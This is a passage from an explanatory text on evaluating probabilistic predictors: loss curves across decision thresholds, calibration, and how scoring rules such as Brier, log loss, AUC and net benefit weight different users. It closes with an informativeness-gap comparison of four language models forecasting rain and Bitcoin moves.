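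*Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) connects this question to Lorenz curves, which economists use to show income inequality. Here, the curve plots the running share of the total probability as cases are added from the lowest probability to the highest. The lowest 60 cases hold a third of the total with A and none with B, while the lowest 90 hold half with A and three quarters with B, so the two Lorenz curves cross. They cross once, as the two Murphy curves do. The paper proves that, for calibrated predictors, the Lorenz curves always cross the same number of times as the Murphy curves.

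Any model that dominates both A and B must have a curve no higher than A's or B's, so its curve can't be higher than D's. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* notes that any two calibrated predictors have a least upper bound like D in the Blackwell order. So in theory there is always a model that serves each user as well as the better of two calibrated models, but whether anyone can build it depends on having access to both.

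### Knowing more and using it well

Calibration alone doesn't explain the extra spread. The obvious source is extra information. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, study ideal forecasts, which give the true chance of an event given everything the forecaster knows. They prove that one ideal forecaster dominates another if their information is nested, meaning the first knows everything the second knows, and perhaps more.

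Under any proper scoring rule, no report has a better expected score than the true chance given what the forecaster sees. The better-informed forecaster reports this chance in every situation. She knows everything her rival knows, so she could work out his report and copy it, but that would not improve her expected score. Her expected score is therefore at least as good as his in every situation, and so also on average.

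A common case is one forecaster predicting the same event on two dates. On Friday a weather office knows everything it knew on Monday, so its Friday forecast of Saturday's rain should dominate its Monday forecast if it uses its information perfectly on both days. If nothing it learned in between changes the forecast, the two are equally good.

In *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*, Tsyplakov (2015) shows that an ideal forecast does at least as well as any other forecast made from the same information, whether or not the other forecast is ideal. He also explains that a tester who doesn't know what information went into a forecast can't confirm that it is ideal. The forecaster might be a central bank with unpublished figures or, in one of his examples, a Roman augur watching birds. The tester can only check whether the forecast is calibrated given the forecast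 itself and whatever else the tester knows.

Sometimes we can rank two forecasts even when neither is ideal. Ehm and colleagues use a property called order sensitivity to show that one forecast dominates another if it always lies between the other forecast and the true chance given the available information. Suppose the true chance is 0.3. With a forecast of 0.4, users with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.4 act when they should not. With a forecast of 0.6, those users make the same mistake, and so does everyone with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Under either forecast, a user with threshold t who makes this mistake loses |t − 0.3| more on average than with the right action, so no user does better with 0.6 than with 0.4.

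A forecast closer to the true probability is better at every threshold only if both forecasts are on the same side of the truth. If the true probability is 0.3, a forecast of 0.2 is closer than one of 0.6, but a user with a threshold of 0.25 should act, and would do so only if given the forecast of 0.6.

Ehm and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who has good evidence about a quantity but gets its sign wrong. Someone who ignores the evidence and always predicts the long-run average dominates this forecaster. The equivalent for probabilities is a forecaster who reports 30% whenever the true chance is 70%, and 70% whenever it is 30%. A constant forecast of 50% always lies between the reported chance and the true one, so every user does at least as well with the constant.

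### Why real models often fall short

Patton (2019) shows in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that if two forecasters have nested information, use correctly specified models and have no estimation error, every suitable score ranks them the same way as squared error. If any of the three conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score. Patton argues that in many realistic settings this is "the norm, not the exception".

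Patton's evidence includes forecasts of US inflation. Federal Reserve staff had the lowest squared error, followed by a survey of professional forecasters and then a survey of consumers. The order changes under scores that penalize overestimates more than underestimates, or the reverse. Patton concludes that anyone who commissions forecasts should tell the forecasters exactly which score will be used.

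Models A and B fail only the first of his conditions, because neither model's grouping of the patients contains the other's. Two AI models from different developers will usually fail all three, since they learn from different data, only approximate its patterns, and have a limited number of examples.

Still, the conditions are sufficient for dominance but not necessary. For example, suppose two medical tests measure different things, and the first gives the right answer for 80% of patients, whether ill or healthy, and the second for 60%. Reversing the first test's result at random one time in three would make it right 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60% of the time, so the second test is equivalent to a garbling of the first. The first therefore dominates, even though it measures nothing that the second does. As Krüger and Ziegel note, dominance depends only on how each forecast is related to the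 outcome, not on how the two forecasts are related to each other.

This also means that a dominated model can be worth using alongside the better one, even though a user who can have only one should pick the better one. Suppose half the patients are ill and the two tests make their errors independently. A positive result on the better test means an 80% chance of illness. If the weaker test is also positive, the chance is 86%, and if it is negative, 73%. A user with a threshold of 75% who has only the better test would treat everyone who is positive on it. With both tests, the user would not treat those who are negative on the weaker one.

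Krüger and Ziegel found a real pair of this type in two forecasts of how much US share prices would swing from day to day, one based on an index derived from option prices and the other on past returns. Across 3,580 trading days, both forecasts passed a calibration test, and the one based on option prices was more spread out. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the forecast based on past returns dominates, but found no evidence against the hypothesis that the one based on option prices does.

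They also prove a result for two models that work from the same information but make errors in using it. If each model's errors are equally likely to be too high or too low by any given amount, the model whose errors tend to be smaller dominates. A user whose threshold is a distance d above the true chance is misled only if the model overestimates that chance by more than d. The probability of this is half the probability of an error larger than d in either direction, so at every d it is lower for the model whose errors tend to be smaller.

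This might describe two models that learn the same relationship from different amounts of data, but it doesn't describe an overconfident model, which makes high probabilities too high and low ones too low.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose half of 100 new cases are positive. An overconfident model gives a probability of 0.9 to 50 cases, of which 30 (60%) are positive, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 20 (40%) are positive. A second model gives 0.5 to every case. The last column shows the overconfident model after recalibration, which replaces 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.1 with 0.4.

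| Threshold | Overconfident | Constant 0.5 | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 50t | 50t | 50t |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 20 | 50t | 50t |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 20 | 50t | 20 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 50(1 − t) | 20 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 20 | 50(1 − t) | 50(1 − t) |
| Above 0.9 | 50(1 − t) | 50(1 − t) | 50(1 − t) |

A user with a threshold of 0.8 loses 20 with the overconfident model and 10 with the constant. She acts on 50 cases because the model gives them a probability of 90%, but their real rate is 60%, so she should not act on them. A user with a threshold of 0.5 loses 20 with the overconfident model and 25 with the constant, because the model correctly separates the likelier cases from the less likely ones and he doesn't need to know how much likelier they are. The overconfident model is better than the constant at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, worse between 0.1 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.9,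 and equal to it below 0.1 and above 0.9.

Recalibration restores the model's dominance over the constant forecast, but only weakly, because most users do equally well with both. The recalibrated model also dominates the overconfident one. Recalibrating any model gives a forecast that dominates the original in this way. This follows from Tsyplakov's result, because the recalibrated forecast is the ideal forecast for someone who knows only the original model's forecast for each case.

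Tsyplakov splits a forecast's expected score into the score of its recalibrated version and a penalty for miscalibration. The overconfident model has a Brier score of 0.33, which recalibration lowers to 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.6. The constant scores 0.25, so recalibration takes the overconfident model from clearly worse than the constant to slightly better. Recalibration removes the penalty but adds no information, so it can't help with a pair like A and B, which are already calibrated.

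A calibrated model does not always beat a miscalibrated one. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* describes a place where it rains on half of all days. One predictor always gives a 50% chance of rain, which is perfectly calibrated. The other gives 0%, 49%, 51% or 100%, and is miscalibrated because it rains on 51% of the days when it gives 49% and on 49% of the days when it gives 51%. But it uses those two values on only 1% of days. On the rest it gives 0% or 100% and is always right.

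Over 20,000 days, a user with a threshold below 0.49 has 100 false alarms with this predictor and 10,000 with the constant. A user with a threshold above 0.51 misses 100 rainy days instead of 10,000. Users in between have 51 false alarms and 51 misses, for a loss of 51, compared with at least 4,900 with the constant. The miscalibrated predictor dominates because its calibration error is tiny compared with the information its forecasts carry about rain.

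### Can users recalibrate for themselves?

The right comparison depends on whether users can correct for a model's miscalibration. Like the clinic that lowered its cut-off, a user who knows that "0.9" from the overconfident model means 60% can treat its outputs as labels for two groups of cases. If all users can do this, the Blackwell order is the right comparison, and it ranks the overconfident model above the constant. If users instead act on the numbers as given, the curves in the table apply and neither model dominates.

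Users need records to make the correction, often many of them. If a hospital followed up 50 patients with a forecast of 0.9 and found 30 of them ill, it would estimate the true rate at 60%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so a surgeon with a threshold of 0.7 still couldn't be sure whether to operate. It seems better for the developer to recalibrate once for everyone, but the same correction may not be right for hospitals with different patients. Tsyplakov doubts that perfect calibration can be achieved in practice.

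Simple corrections can remove most of a model's calibration error. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an image classifier that recognises cancerous white blood cells with about 94% accuracy but produces overly cautious probabilities. Recalibration reduced its calibration error, measured by the penalty term of the Brier score, from 0.036 to 0.005 without changing its accuracy.

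The same study used the Blackwell order to find out what people learn from such a model. Three hundred novices judged how likely cells were to be cancerous, before and after a practice round with the classifier's predictions. One group saw the classifier's original cautious probabilities, another saw the recalibrated ones, and the third saw only a yes or no. When they later worked without the classifier, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated.

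These people might have learned which cells are hard to judge, or only to sound less sure about everything. To tell which, the researchers recalibrated the participants' judgments from before and after, and compared their spread. Recalibration undoes any uniform change in confidence, so any remaining gain must come from telling the cells apart better. The later judgments ranked only barely above the earlier ones, by about the same amount in all three groups. The participants seem to have picked up the classifier's generally lower confidence and little else. The researchers had not planned this comparison and judged the curves by eye, so it is weaker evidence than the improvement in calibration.

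## Whose costs does a single average score favour?

Neither A nor B is better for every user, so anyone who ranks them by a single number has to decide how much weight to give each user's loss. Choosing a standard score sets these weights, often without the tester noticing. Accuracy gives weight only to users with a threshold of 0.5. The Brier score gives all thresholds the same weight. The log loss gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at t = 0.5, about 11 at t = 0.1 and about 101 at t = 0.01.

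| Score | Thresholds that count | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Only 0.5 | 90% | 80% | A |
| Brier score | All equally | 0.089 | 0.100 | A |
| Log loss | Mostly those near 0 and 1 | 0.314 | 0.277 | B |

Every row uses the same models and cases, and only the weights differ. The two loss curves cross at t = 1/3, with B lower to the left and A lower to the right. With equal weights, the area between the curves is 1.1 on B's side and 1.7 on A's side, so A scores better. With the log loss's weights, the areas are 12.3 and 8.6, so B scores better.

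The log loss itself comes out of the same calculation. Dividing the two pieces of A's curve by t(1 − t) gives, for the 100 cases,

∫ 80/(1 − t) dt from 0 to 1/9, plus ∫ 10/t dt from 1/9 to 1 = 80 ln(9/8) + 10 ln 9 = 31.4,

or 0.314 per case. The Brier score is twice the area under the loss curve, again per case. Flores and colleagues state this theorem without the two, although their own proof ends with it. Dropping it changes no ranking but halves every score.

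The log loss gives users who consider a miss one to two times as bad as a false alarm the same total weight as users who consider it 100 to 200 times as bad. The Brier score gives only a tenth of its weight to users who consider a miss at least nine times as bad as a false alarm, like the doctor who orders a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer. Half of its weight goes to users who consider a false alarm worse than a miss.

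*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) discusses an event with a true chance of 10%. A forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%, even though many people would prefer the warning that the 25% forecast gives. The forecast of 0 leads to the wrong decision for users whose threshold for acting is below 10%, while the forecast of 25% does so for those with thresholds between 10% and 25%, which is a wider range. Under the log loss, the forecast of 25% is better, because the forecast of 0 has an infinite expected score.

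The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected to the log loss because it treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin", a value judgment he found unacceptable. But a forecast of zero is a serious mistake for someone who would pay to protect against a one-in-a-thousand disaster. Selten's objection amounts to a judgment about how many such users there are and how much their losses should count.

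### When each model brings its own weights

Medical researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, which appeared in the earlier example with a million cases a month. The curve plots the share of positive cases above a cut-off against the share of negative cases above it, for every possible cut-off. The area is 0.75 for A and 0.875 for B, so B is better by this measure.

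Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, grants that the area under the ROC curve has the appeal of objectivity, since it needs no input from the user, but he objects that it weights users differently for each model. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, call this fundamentally incoherent, because how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm should not depend on the model being tested.

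For a calibrated model, the weights come from the model's own forecasts. If a share π of the cases is positive,

AUC = 1 − (average loss per case) / (2π(1 − π)),

where the average runs over thresholds equal to the forecasts that the model gives. A gives 1/9 to 90% of cases and 1 to the rest, so 90% of its weight falls on users with a threshold of 1/9. B gives 0.5 to 40% of cases and 0 to the rest, so 40% of its weight falls on the threshold of 0.5 and 60% on 0. We can try both sets of weights on both models:

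| Weights taken from | Average loss with A | Average loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| A's forecasts | 8 | 2 |
| B's forecasts | 2 | 4 |

B is better under A's weights, and A is better under B's weights. The ROC area compares A's loss of 8 under A's weights with B's loss of 4 under B's weights, not the two models under the same weights. These are losses per 100 cases, so the formula gives 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75 for A and 1 − 0.04/0.32 = 0.875 for B.

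Hand's alternative, the H measure, fixes one weighting for all models in advance. According to Flores and colleagues, he recommended weights proportional to t(1 − t), which are highest at t = 0.5. With these weights, A's average loss is 4.9 and B's is 6.3, so A is now better.

Other researchers defended the ROC area, including Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. According to *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), the defenders replied that Hand's assumptions are unnatural, and that the area is consistent under slightly different assumptions that don't require anyone to guess a distribution of costs.

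The area makes sense for users who must fill a quota of cases but don't yet know its size, and Flores and colleagues recommend it for them. If every quota from none of the cases to all of them is equally likely, the average share of positives that the user finds is π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC, which is 0.7 with A and 0.8 with B. Both models are now averaged over the same quotas, so Hand's objection no longer applies. The weighting is still debatable, because a clinic that can see 10% of its patients gains nothing from a model that does well at a quota of 80%.

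### Choosing a fixed number of cases

If the quota is known, the users' costs drop out of the comparison. Suppose a user must act on exactly K cases, P of the cases are positive, and the model's top K include h of them. The user then has K − h false alarms and P − h misses, for a threshold loss of

t(K − h) + (1 − t)(P − h) = tK + (1 − t)P − h.

Only h depends on the model, so the clinic and the surgeon would agree on the better model if they had the same quota, however differently they feel about misses. With a quota of ten, A finds ten positives and B finds five on average, because B doesn't separate positives from negatives among its top 40 cases. With a quota of 40, A finds about 13 and B finds all 20. A is better for quotas up to 22, and B is better from 23 to 99.

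So users with quotas can still disagree about which model is better, but because their capacities differ, not their costs. The calculation also depends on the user wanting to fill the quota. A surgeon with 40 free slots and a threshold of 0.6 would do better to leave most of the slots empty.

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for whether a score fits a given type of decision. A score is decision-aligned if some weighting of those decisions produces a weighted average result that always ranks models exactly as the score does, including ties. Accuracy, the Brier score and the log loss all pass for yes-or-no decisions but fail for quotas smaller than the whole set of cases. If a model changes its forecasts for cases far down the list without changing their order, these scores can change even though the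 user picks the same cases.

### A score that matches no weighting

Expected calibration error fails the test for both types of decision. To calculate it, a tester sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and in each bin measures the gap between the average forecast and the share of positives. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

Models A and B and the constant model C all have a calibration error of zero. B has a lower loss than C at every threshold between 0 and 0.5, and A has a lower loss than C at every threshold between 1/9 and 1. These ranges cover every threshold between 0 and 1, so however we weight the thresholds, at least one of A and B has a lower average loss than C. No weighting can therefore reproduce the three-way tie in calibration error.

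Schneider and colleagues prove the point differently. A user's total loss is a sum over cases, so changing one forecast has the same effect on it whatever the other forecasts are. The effect on calibration error can depend on the other forecasts. Suppose one of three patients is ill and all three forecasts fall in the bin from 0.3 to 0.4. If two of the forecasts are 0.34, raising the third from 0.32 to 0.35 increases the calibration error from 0 to 0.01. If those two are 0.325 instead, the same change reduces the error from 0.01 to 0. Yet in both cases only users with thresholds between 0.32 and 0.35 would treat the third patient differently, and whether the change helps them depends only on whether that patient is ill.

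### The dispute over decision curves

In medicine, the argument about weights has centred on decision curves, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold. For n patients,

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false alarms)/n × t/(1 − t),

where a true positive is an ill patient whom the user treats. The factor t/(1 − t) converts false alarms into true positives. At the clinic's threshold of 0.1, nine false alarms cancel out one true positive. The clinic's net benefit is 0.111 with A and 0.178 with B, so switching to B is worth about seven extra true positives per 100 patients.

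Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals π − L/(1 − t), where L is the threshold loss per case. So at any given threshold, the model with the lower threshold loss has the higher net benefit, and a decision curve ranks models in the same order as a Murphy diagram.

In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue that doctors should choose between tests by net benefit at plausible thresholds. In their main example, cancer has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, but missing the spread leads to a recurrence. One test detects the spread in 95% of the patients who have it and clears 50% of those who don't. The other detects 50% and clears 95%.

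| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit, t = 0.05 | Net benefit, t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |

These Brier scores count a positive result as a forecast of 1 and a negative result as a forecast of 0. If each result instead counts as a forecast equal to the share of patients with that result who are ill, the scores are closer, at 0.139 for the sensitive test and 0.117 for the specific test, which is still better. Even treating no one has a better Brier score than using the sensitive test, though it would leave every case of spread untreated.

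The problem comes from how the Brier score weights thresholds. In the table, the two tests have equal net benefit at a threshold of 20%. The sensitive test is better below that and the specific test above it, so 80% of the score's weight goes to thresholds that favour the specific test. These include thresholds such as 80%, but few doctors would want to be that sure cancer had spread before doing a fairly harmless operation.

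Flores and colleagues agree that these thresholds are implausible, but conclude that one should still average, over a plausible range such as 5% to 20%. Their method raises every forecast below the range to its lower end and lowers every forecast above the range to its upper end. It then takes the ordinary Brier score of the adjusted forecasts, subtracts the Brier score of the outcomes adjusted in the same way, and divides by the width of the range.

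For model B and the range from 5% to 20%, the forecasts of 0.5 become 0.2 and the forecasts of 0 become 0.05. The sum of squared errors over the 100 cases is 13.75. Using the outcomes themselves as forecasts, replaced in the same way (1 becomes 0.2 and 0 becomes 0.05), gives a sum of 13. Dividing the difference of 0.75 by the range's width of 0.15 gives 5, which is twice B's average threshold loss of 2.5 over the range. A's average threshold loss over the range is 7.6, so B is much better for these users, although A has the better Brier score over all thresholds.

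Flores and colleagues also repeated the 2017 paper's simulation of tests and models. The average over 5% to 20% ranked them in the same order as net benefit at 5%, except that treating everyone does badly near 20% and so fell behind the specific test. The simulated prediction models differ slightly from the originals, but the figures for the two tests match those in the 2017 paper.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Assel and colleagues accept the Brier score as an overall measure of prediction quality, have used it when developing their own models, and say that they did not study versions that take costs into account. They also admit that net benefit is harder to use when the ranking of models changes within the plausible range. An average score is most useful in that case, though it still doesn't show which users would be worse off.

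Whether to average net benefit itself remains in dispute. Net benefit gives every successful treatment the same value. Flores and colleagues object that patients may agree on the value of survival but differ on how bad the side effects are, and a patient who minds them more gains less from a treatment that works. Averaging threshold losses allows for this because the loss from a miss is 1 − t, which is smaller for patients with higher thresholds. Choosing between the two averages again requires a judgment about how to compare stakes between people, which can't be inferred from any one person's choices.

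The same objection applies to other common scores, such as the F score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that the test flags. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) consider a cancer scenario where missing a case can be fatal. The usual version of the F score was highest for a test with greater specificity, while net benefit was highest for the most sensitive test.

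### What researchers report, and what they can miss

A survey by Flores and colleagues of 2,610 papers shows that researchers rarely choose weights to suit the decision. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 56% at one general machine-learning conference and 61% at a conference on fairness and accountability reported accuracy. At a health conference, 79% reported the area under the ROC curve and 34% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% reported a proper score such as the Brier score or the log loss. The survey used a language model to read the papers, and Flores and colleagues checked only a handful of its readings by hand, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

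Their breast-cancer example shows how this can cause problems. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but guidelines differ on whether the risk cut-off should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compared two logistic regression models and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They had modified one XGBoost version to focus on the 2% cut-off.

The modified version had by far the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, and the worst log loss. But for thresholds between 1.66% and 3% it was the best of the four, as expected of a model built for a 2% threshold. Over that range, its Brier-type score was about 18% lower than the others' and its log-type score about 20% lower. Anyone who had chosen by the usual scores would have rejected the best model for this decision.

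### Weighting by plausible costs

A range gives equal weight to every user inside it and none to users outside it. Schneider and colleagues propose a smoother alternative, prior-weighted utility metrics. The tester chooses a prior probability for each threshold and uses these probabilities to weight the average of users' results. For yes-or-no decisions, Schneider and colleagues use a prior that peaks at a threshold of 0.1. At its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, a miss is about 29, 6 and 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. With this prior, A's average loss is 6.9 and B's is 3.3.

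They tested the idea by training ten types of model, including logistic regression, random forests and several neural networks, on each of five public datasets. They drew five thresholds from the prior, ranked the models by their results at each one, and compared these rankings with the rankings by each score. They repeated this for 100 random divisions of the data. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The median results were:

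| Dataset | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | Prior-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Mushroom | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The prior-weighted score did best on every dataset, but it had an advantage because the test thresholds came from its own prior. Its lead over the best of accuracy, the Brier score and the log loss was 0.07 to 0.09, or about two of the 45 pairs of models. Even with the right prior, it would rank 10% to 21% of the pairs in the wrong order for a typical user, because no single ranking can suit users whose thresholds differ.

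The results were weaker for users with quotas. A version of the score for users who select around 1% of cases had a median agreement of 1.00 on the mushroom data, but only 0.09 on the sonar data and −0.11 on the ionosphere data. Schneider and colleagues suggest that selecting so few cases may be so easy on many of these datasets that it doesn't separate the models.

Three case studies used payoffs that did not come from the priors. For credit approval, the prior-weighted score agreed best with the lender's results, although on one of the two datasets the real thresholds were far from the prior. For choosing loans on a peer-to-peer lending site, the quota version came second. For a wind farm bidding in the electricity market, the prior-weighted scores had the highest median agreement, but only 0.16, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile included zero. The paper describes this agreement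 as stable and positive, which seems to overstate it.

In a further test, Schneider and colleagues kept the score's prior but drew the users' thresholds from priors that peaked at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Agreement fell only slightly, even with the peak at 0.9, where users mind false alarms far more than misses. They take this as evidence that a wrong prior does little harm. The result may also mean that, on these datasets, the same models tended to do well at most thresholds. For a pair like A and B, whose curves cross, a wrong prior can lead to the wrong choice of model.

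### Who chooses the weights

Schneider and colleagues advise testers to consult experts and the literature, and to start from a single judgment, such as that a miss is typically ten times as bad as a false alarm. They then advise checking that the extremes of the prior describe plausible users and repeating the comparison with a different prior, but not adjusting the prior to the test results. Flores and colleagues think even this is too hard, because practitioners can't easily say how spread out a prior should be, though they can often say which thresholds are implausibly low or high.

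The evidence for either choice is often poor. The breast-cancer range came from published guidelines, but few decisions have such guidelines. The prior that peaks at 0.1 rests on a rule of thumb that misses are usually worse than false alarms, not on a survey of users. Asking people directly may not help much, since the health workers in the tuberculosis studies named a threshold far above the one the harms implied. Thresholds in those studies also differed so much between patients with the same disease that a range covering them all would exclude very little.

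A user who is unsure of their own threshold can reasonably choose the prior themselves. A leaderboard's prior covers many people, so whoever sets it decides whose losses count for more. That person needs to know how many users have each threshold and how much each user has at stake, which can't be inferred from the thresholds. A developer who has already seen the loss curves could pick a prior that makes their own model win, and Schneider and colleagues warn that readers might not notice. Either A or B could win this way, so testers should publish the prior and choose it before they see the results.

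Sometimes a tester can avoid most of these difficulties by looking at where the curves cross. The curves for A and B cross only once, at 1/3. If all the plausible thresholds are below that, B is at least as good as A under any prior restricted to those thresholds, and the tester doesn't need to know anything else about the users' costs.

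## When neither model wins everywhere, how large is the difference and how certain is it?

The point where two loss curves cross shows which model each user should choose, but not how much the choice matters. The curves for A and B cross at a threshold of 1/3. A user with a threshold of 0.34 loses 6.6 per 100 cases with A and 6.8 with B, and might as well choose whichever is cheaper to run. At 0.5, the losses are 5 with A and 10 with B. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the 100 cases are only a sample.

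### The informativeness gap

*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* measures the difference by the most that any user could gain from switching. The informativeness gap of A over B is the largest amount by which A's average payoff exceeds B's in any decision problem, for users who take the forecasts at face value. The definition needs a limit on the stakes, because multiplying a user's costs by a million would otherwise multiply the gap by a million too. The limit is that the payoff of an action may differ by at most 1 between a positive and a negative case:

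gap of A over B = max (average payoff with A − average payoff with B), where |u(a, 1) − u(a, 0)| ≤ 1 for every action a.

The maximum can be found from the two loss curves, without searching through all decision problems. Like the doctor with three options, any user can be split into users with one threshold each, weighted by the changes of slope in the best payoff. The user's gain from A is then a weighted sum of the differences between the two curves. Under the limit on stakes, the slope lies between −1 and 1, so the weights add up to at most 2. The gain is largest when all the weight is on the threshold where A's curve is furthest below B's. The gap is therefore twice that vertical distance, measured per case.

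A's curve is furthest below B's at a threshold of 0.5, where A's loss per case is 0.05 and B's is 0.10. The gap is twice this difference, so A's gap over B is 0.10. B's curve is furthest below A's at a threshold of 1/9, where B's loss is 0.022 and A's is 0.089, so B's gap over A is 0.133. Dimitriadis and colleagues double every loss in their diagrams, so the gap there is the largest vertical distance between the curves.

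A's advantage reaches 0.10 for the user who gains half a unit from each right decision and loses half a unit from each wrong one. A is right in 90 cases out of 100 and B in 80, so this user averages 0.4 units per case with A and 0.3 with B. At a threshold of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means a difference of ten percentage points in accuracy.

Each pair of models has two gaps, one in each direction. If one model's gap over the other is zero, no user gains by switching to it from the other, so the other model dominates. For example, C's gap over A is zero because A dominates C. The Blackwell order shows only whether one model dominates the other, but the gaps also measure the size of the advantage. The gap over C is 0.16 for A and 0.24 for B, and it would be 0.32 for a perfect model.

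Two models can have similar Brier scores and still suit different users. The difference between their Brier scores is the average difference between their doubled loss curves, so A's advantages at some thresholds cancel B's at others. For A and B this average is 0.011, about a tenth of either gap.

For calibrated models, the paper first approaches the gap through the earth mover's distance, the least total movement of probability that turns one set of forecasts into another. It proves that the gap equals a relaxed version of this distance, and that the ordinary version can't replace it. For example, if one calibrated forecaster always says 50% and another's forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the earth mover's distance between them is 0.25 in either direction. The gap of the varied forecasts over the constant one is also 0.25, but the gap in the other direction is zero because the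 varied forecasts dominate the constant one.

When both gaps are positive, the paper prefers the model with the larger one. Between A and B, that is B. Choosing B for everyone limits the loss for any user who gets the wrong model to 0.10, compared with 0.133 if everyone used A. But each gap depends only on the threshold where that model's advantage is largest, regardless of how many users have thresholds near it. A hospital that serves only surgeons like the one in the example would choose the wrong model by following this rule. The maximum is easy to restrict to plausible thresholds. For users with thresholds between 5% and 20%, A's gap over B is zero, so B dominates for them.

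### Miscalibrated models

The derivation from the loss curves never assumed calibration, so the same rule works for miscalibrated models. The paper states it as a correction to the area in Blackwell's test, which for a calibrated model equals the reduction in loss compared with acting on every case. For any other model, the paper adds to that area

∫₀ᵗ (p − κ(p)) f(p) dp,

where f is the density of the forecasts and κ(p) is the true share of positives among cases with forecast p. The corrected area again equals the reduction in loss.

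The overconfident model from the earlier example, which predicts 0.9 when the rate is 60% and 0.1 when it is 40%, has a gap of 0.10 over the constant forecast of 0.5, while the constant forecast has a gap of 0.30 over the model. So the overconfident model can harm a user three times as much as it can help one.

Two older measures are special cases of this gap. U-calibration is the gap of a constant forecast, fixed at the overall rate, over the model. Calibration decision loss is the gap of the recalibrated model over the original. The overconfident model scores 0.30 on both. Calibration decision loss is at most twice the expected calibration error. That bound is 0.60 here, so relying on it alone would overstate what a user could lose.

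Tiny changes to forecasts can change the gap a lot. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster says 51% before every dry day and 49% before every wet one. These forecasts are always within one percentage point of a constant 50%. Yet a user with a threshold of 0.5 who follows them gets every day wrong, and the constant forecast's gap over them is about 0.5. The paper proves that no measure can both track the gap closely and change only slightly whenever the forecasts change slightly.

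A tester can estimate a gap from pairs of forecasts and outcomes alone. The number of cases needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the tester will accept, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. The estimator printed in the paper leaves out the factor of two in the definition, so its result must be doubled. If the 100 cases in the running example are a random sample, and the tester fixed the threshold of 1/9 in advance, the 95% confidence interval for B's gap of 0.133 runs from about 0.02 to 0.24. With 400 cases, it would run from about 0.08 to 0.19.

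A tester who looks for the largest difference in the sample will tend to overstate the true difference, because the search picks out thresholds where chance favored one model. Even when two models are equally good, each will usually look better than the other at some threshold in the sample.

### Four language models on rain and Bitcoin

The same paper tests the measure on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. These models are old (GPT-4o mini dates from 2024), so the results are more useful for judging the measure than for judging how well current language models forecast.

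For the weather questions, each model received five readings (temperature, humidity, wind speed, cloud cover and air pressure), was told to use nothing else, and gave the probability of rain on one day or on two days running. For the Bitcoin questions, each model received up to 30 days of prices and a news summary, and gave the probability that the next closing price would be higher by at least a certain amount. The eight amounts were set either in dollars, from $100 to $3,000, or as percentages, from 0.5% to 4%. Comparing six pairs of models on the two weather events and eight Bitcoin events gave 60 comparisons.

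Exact dominance was rare, but the smaller of the two gaps was at most about 0.05 in more than 80% of the comparisons and at most 0.1 in practically all of them. The paper calls such pairs comparable, since one model is never much worse than the other. In nearly 60% of the comparisons, the smaller gap was at most 0.1 and the larger was above 0.1, which the paper counts as a clear preference.

A tolerance of 0.1 is generous, though, since it equals ten percentage points of accuracy for a user with a threshold of 0.5. A and B would count as comparable, with a clear preference for B, even though the surgeon loses twice as much with B as with A. The rarity of some events also limited how large the gaps could be. The rarest Bitcoin event happened about 6% of the time, and for calibrated forecasts of such an event the gap cannot exceed 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.11.

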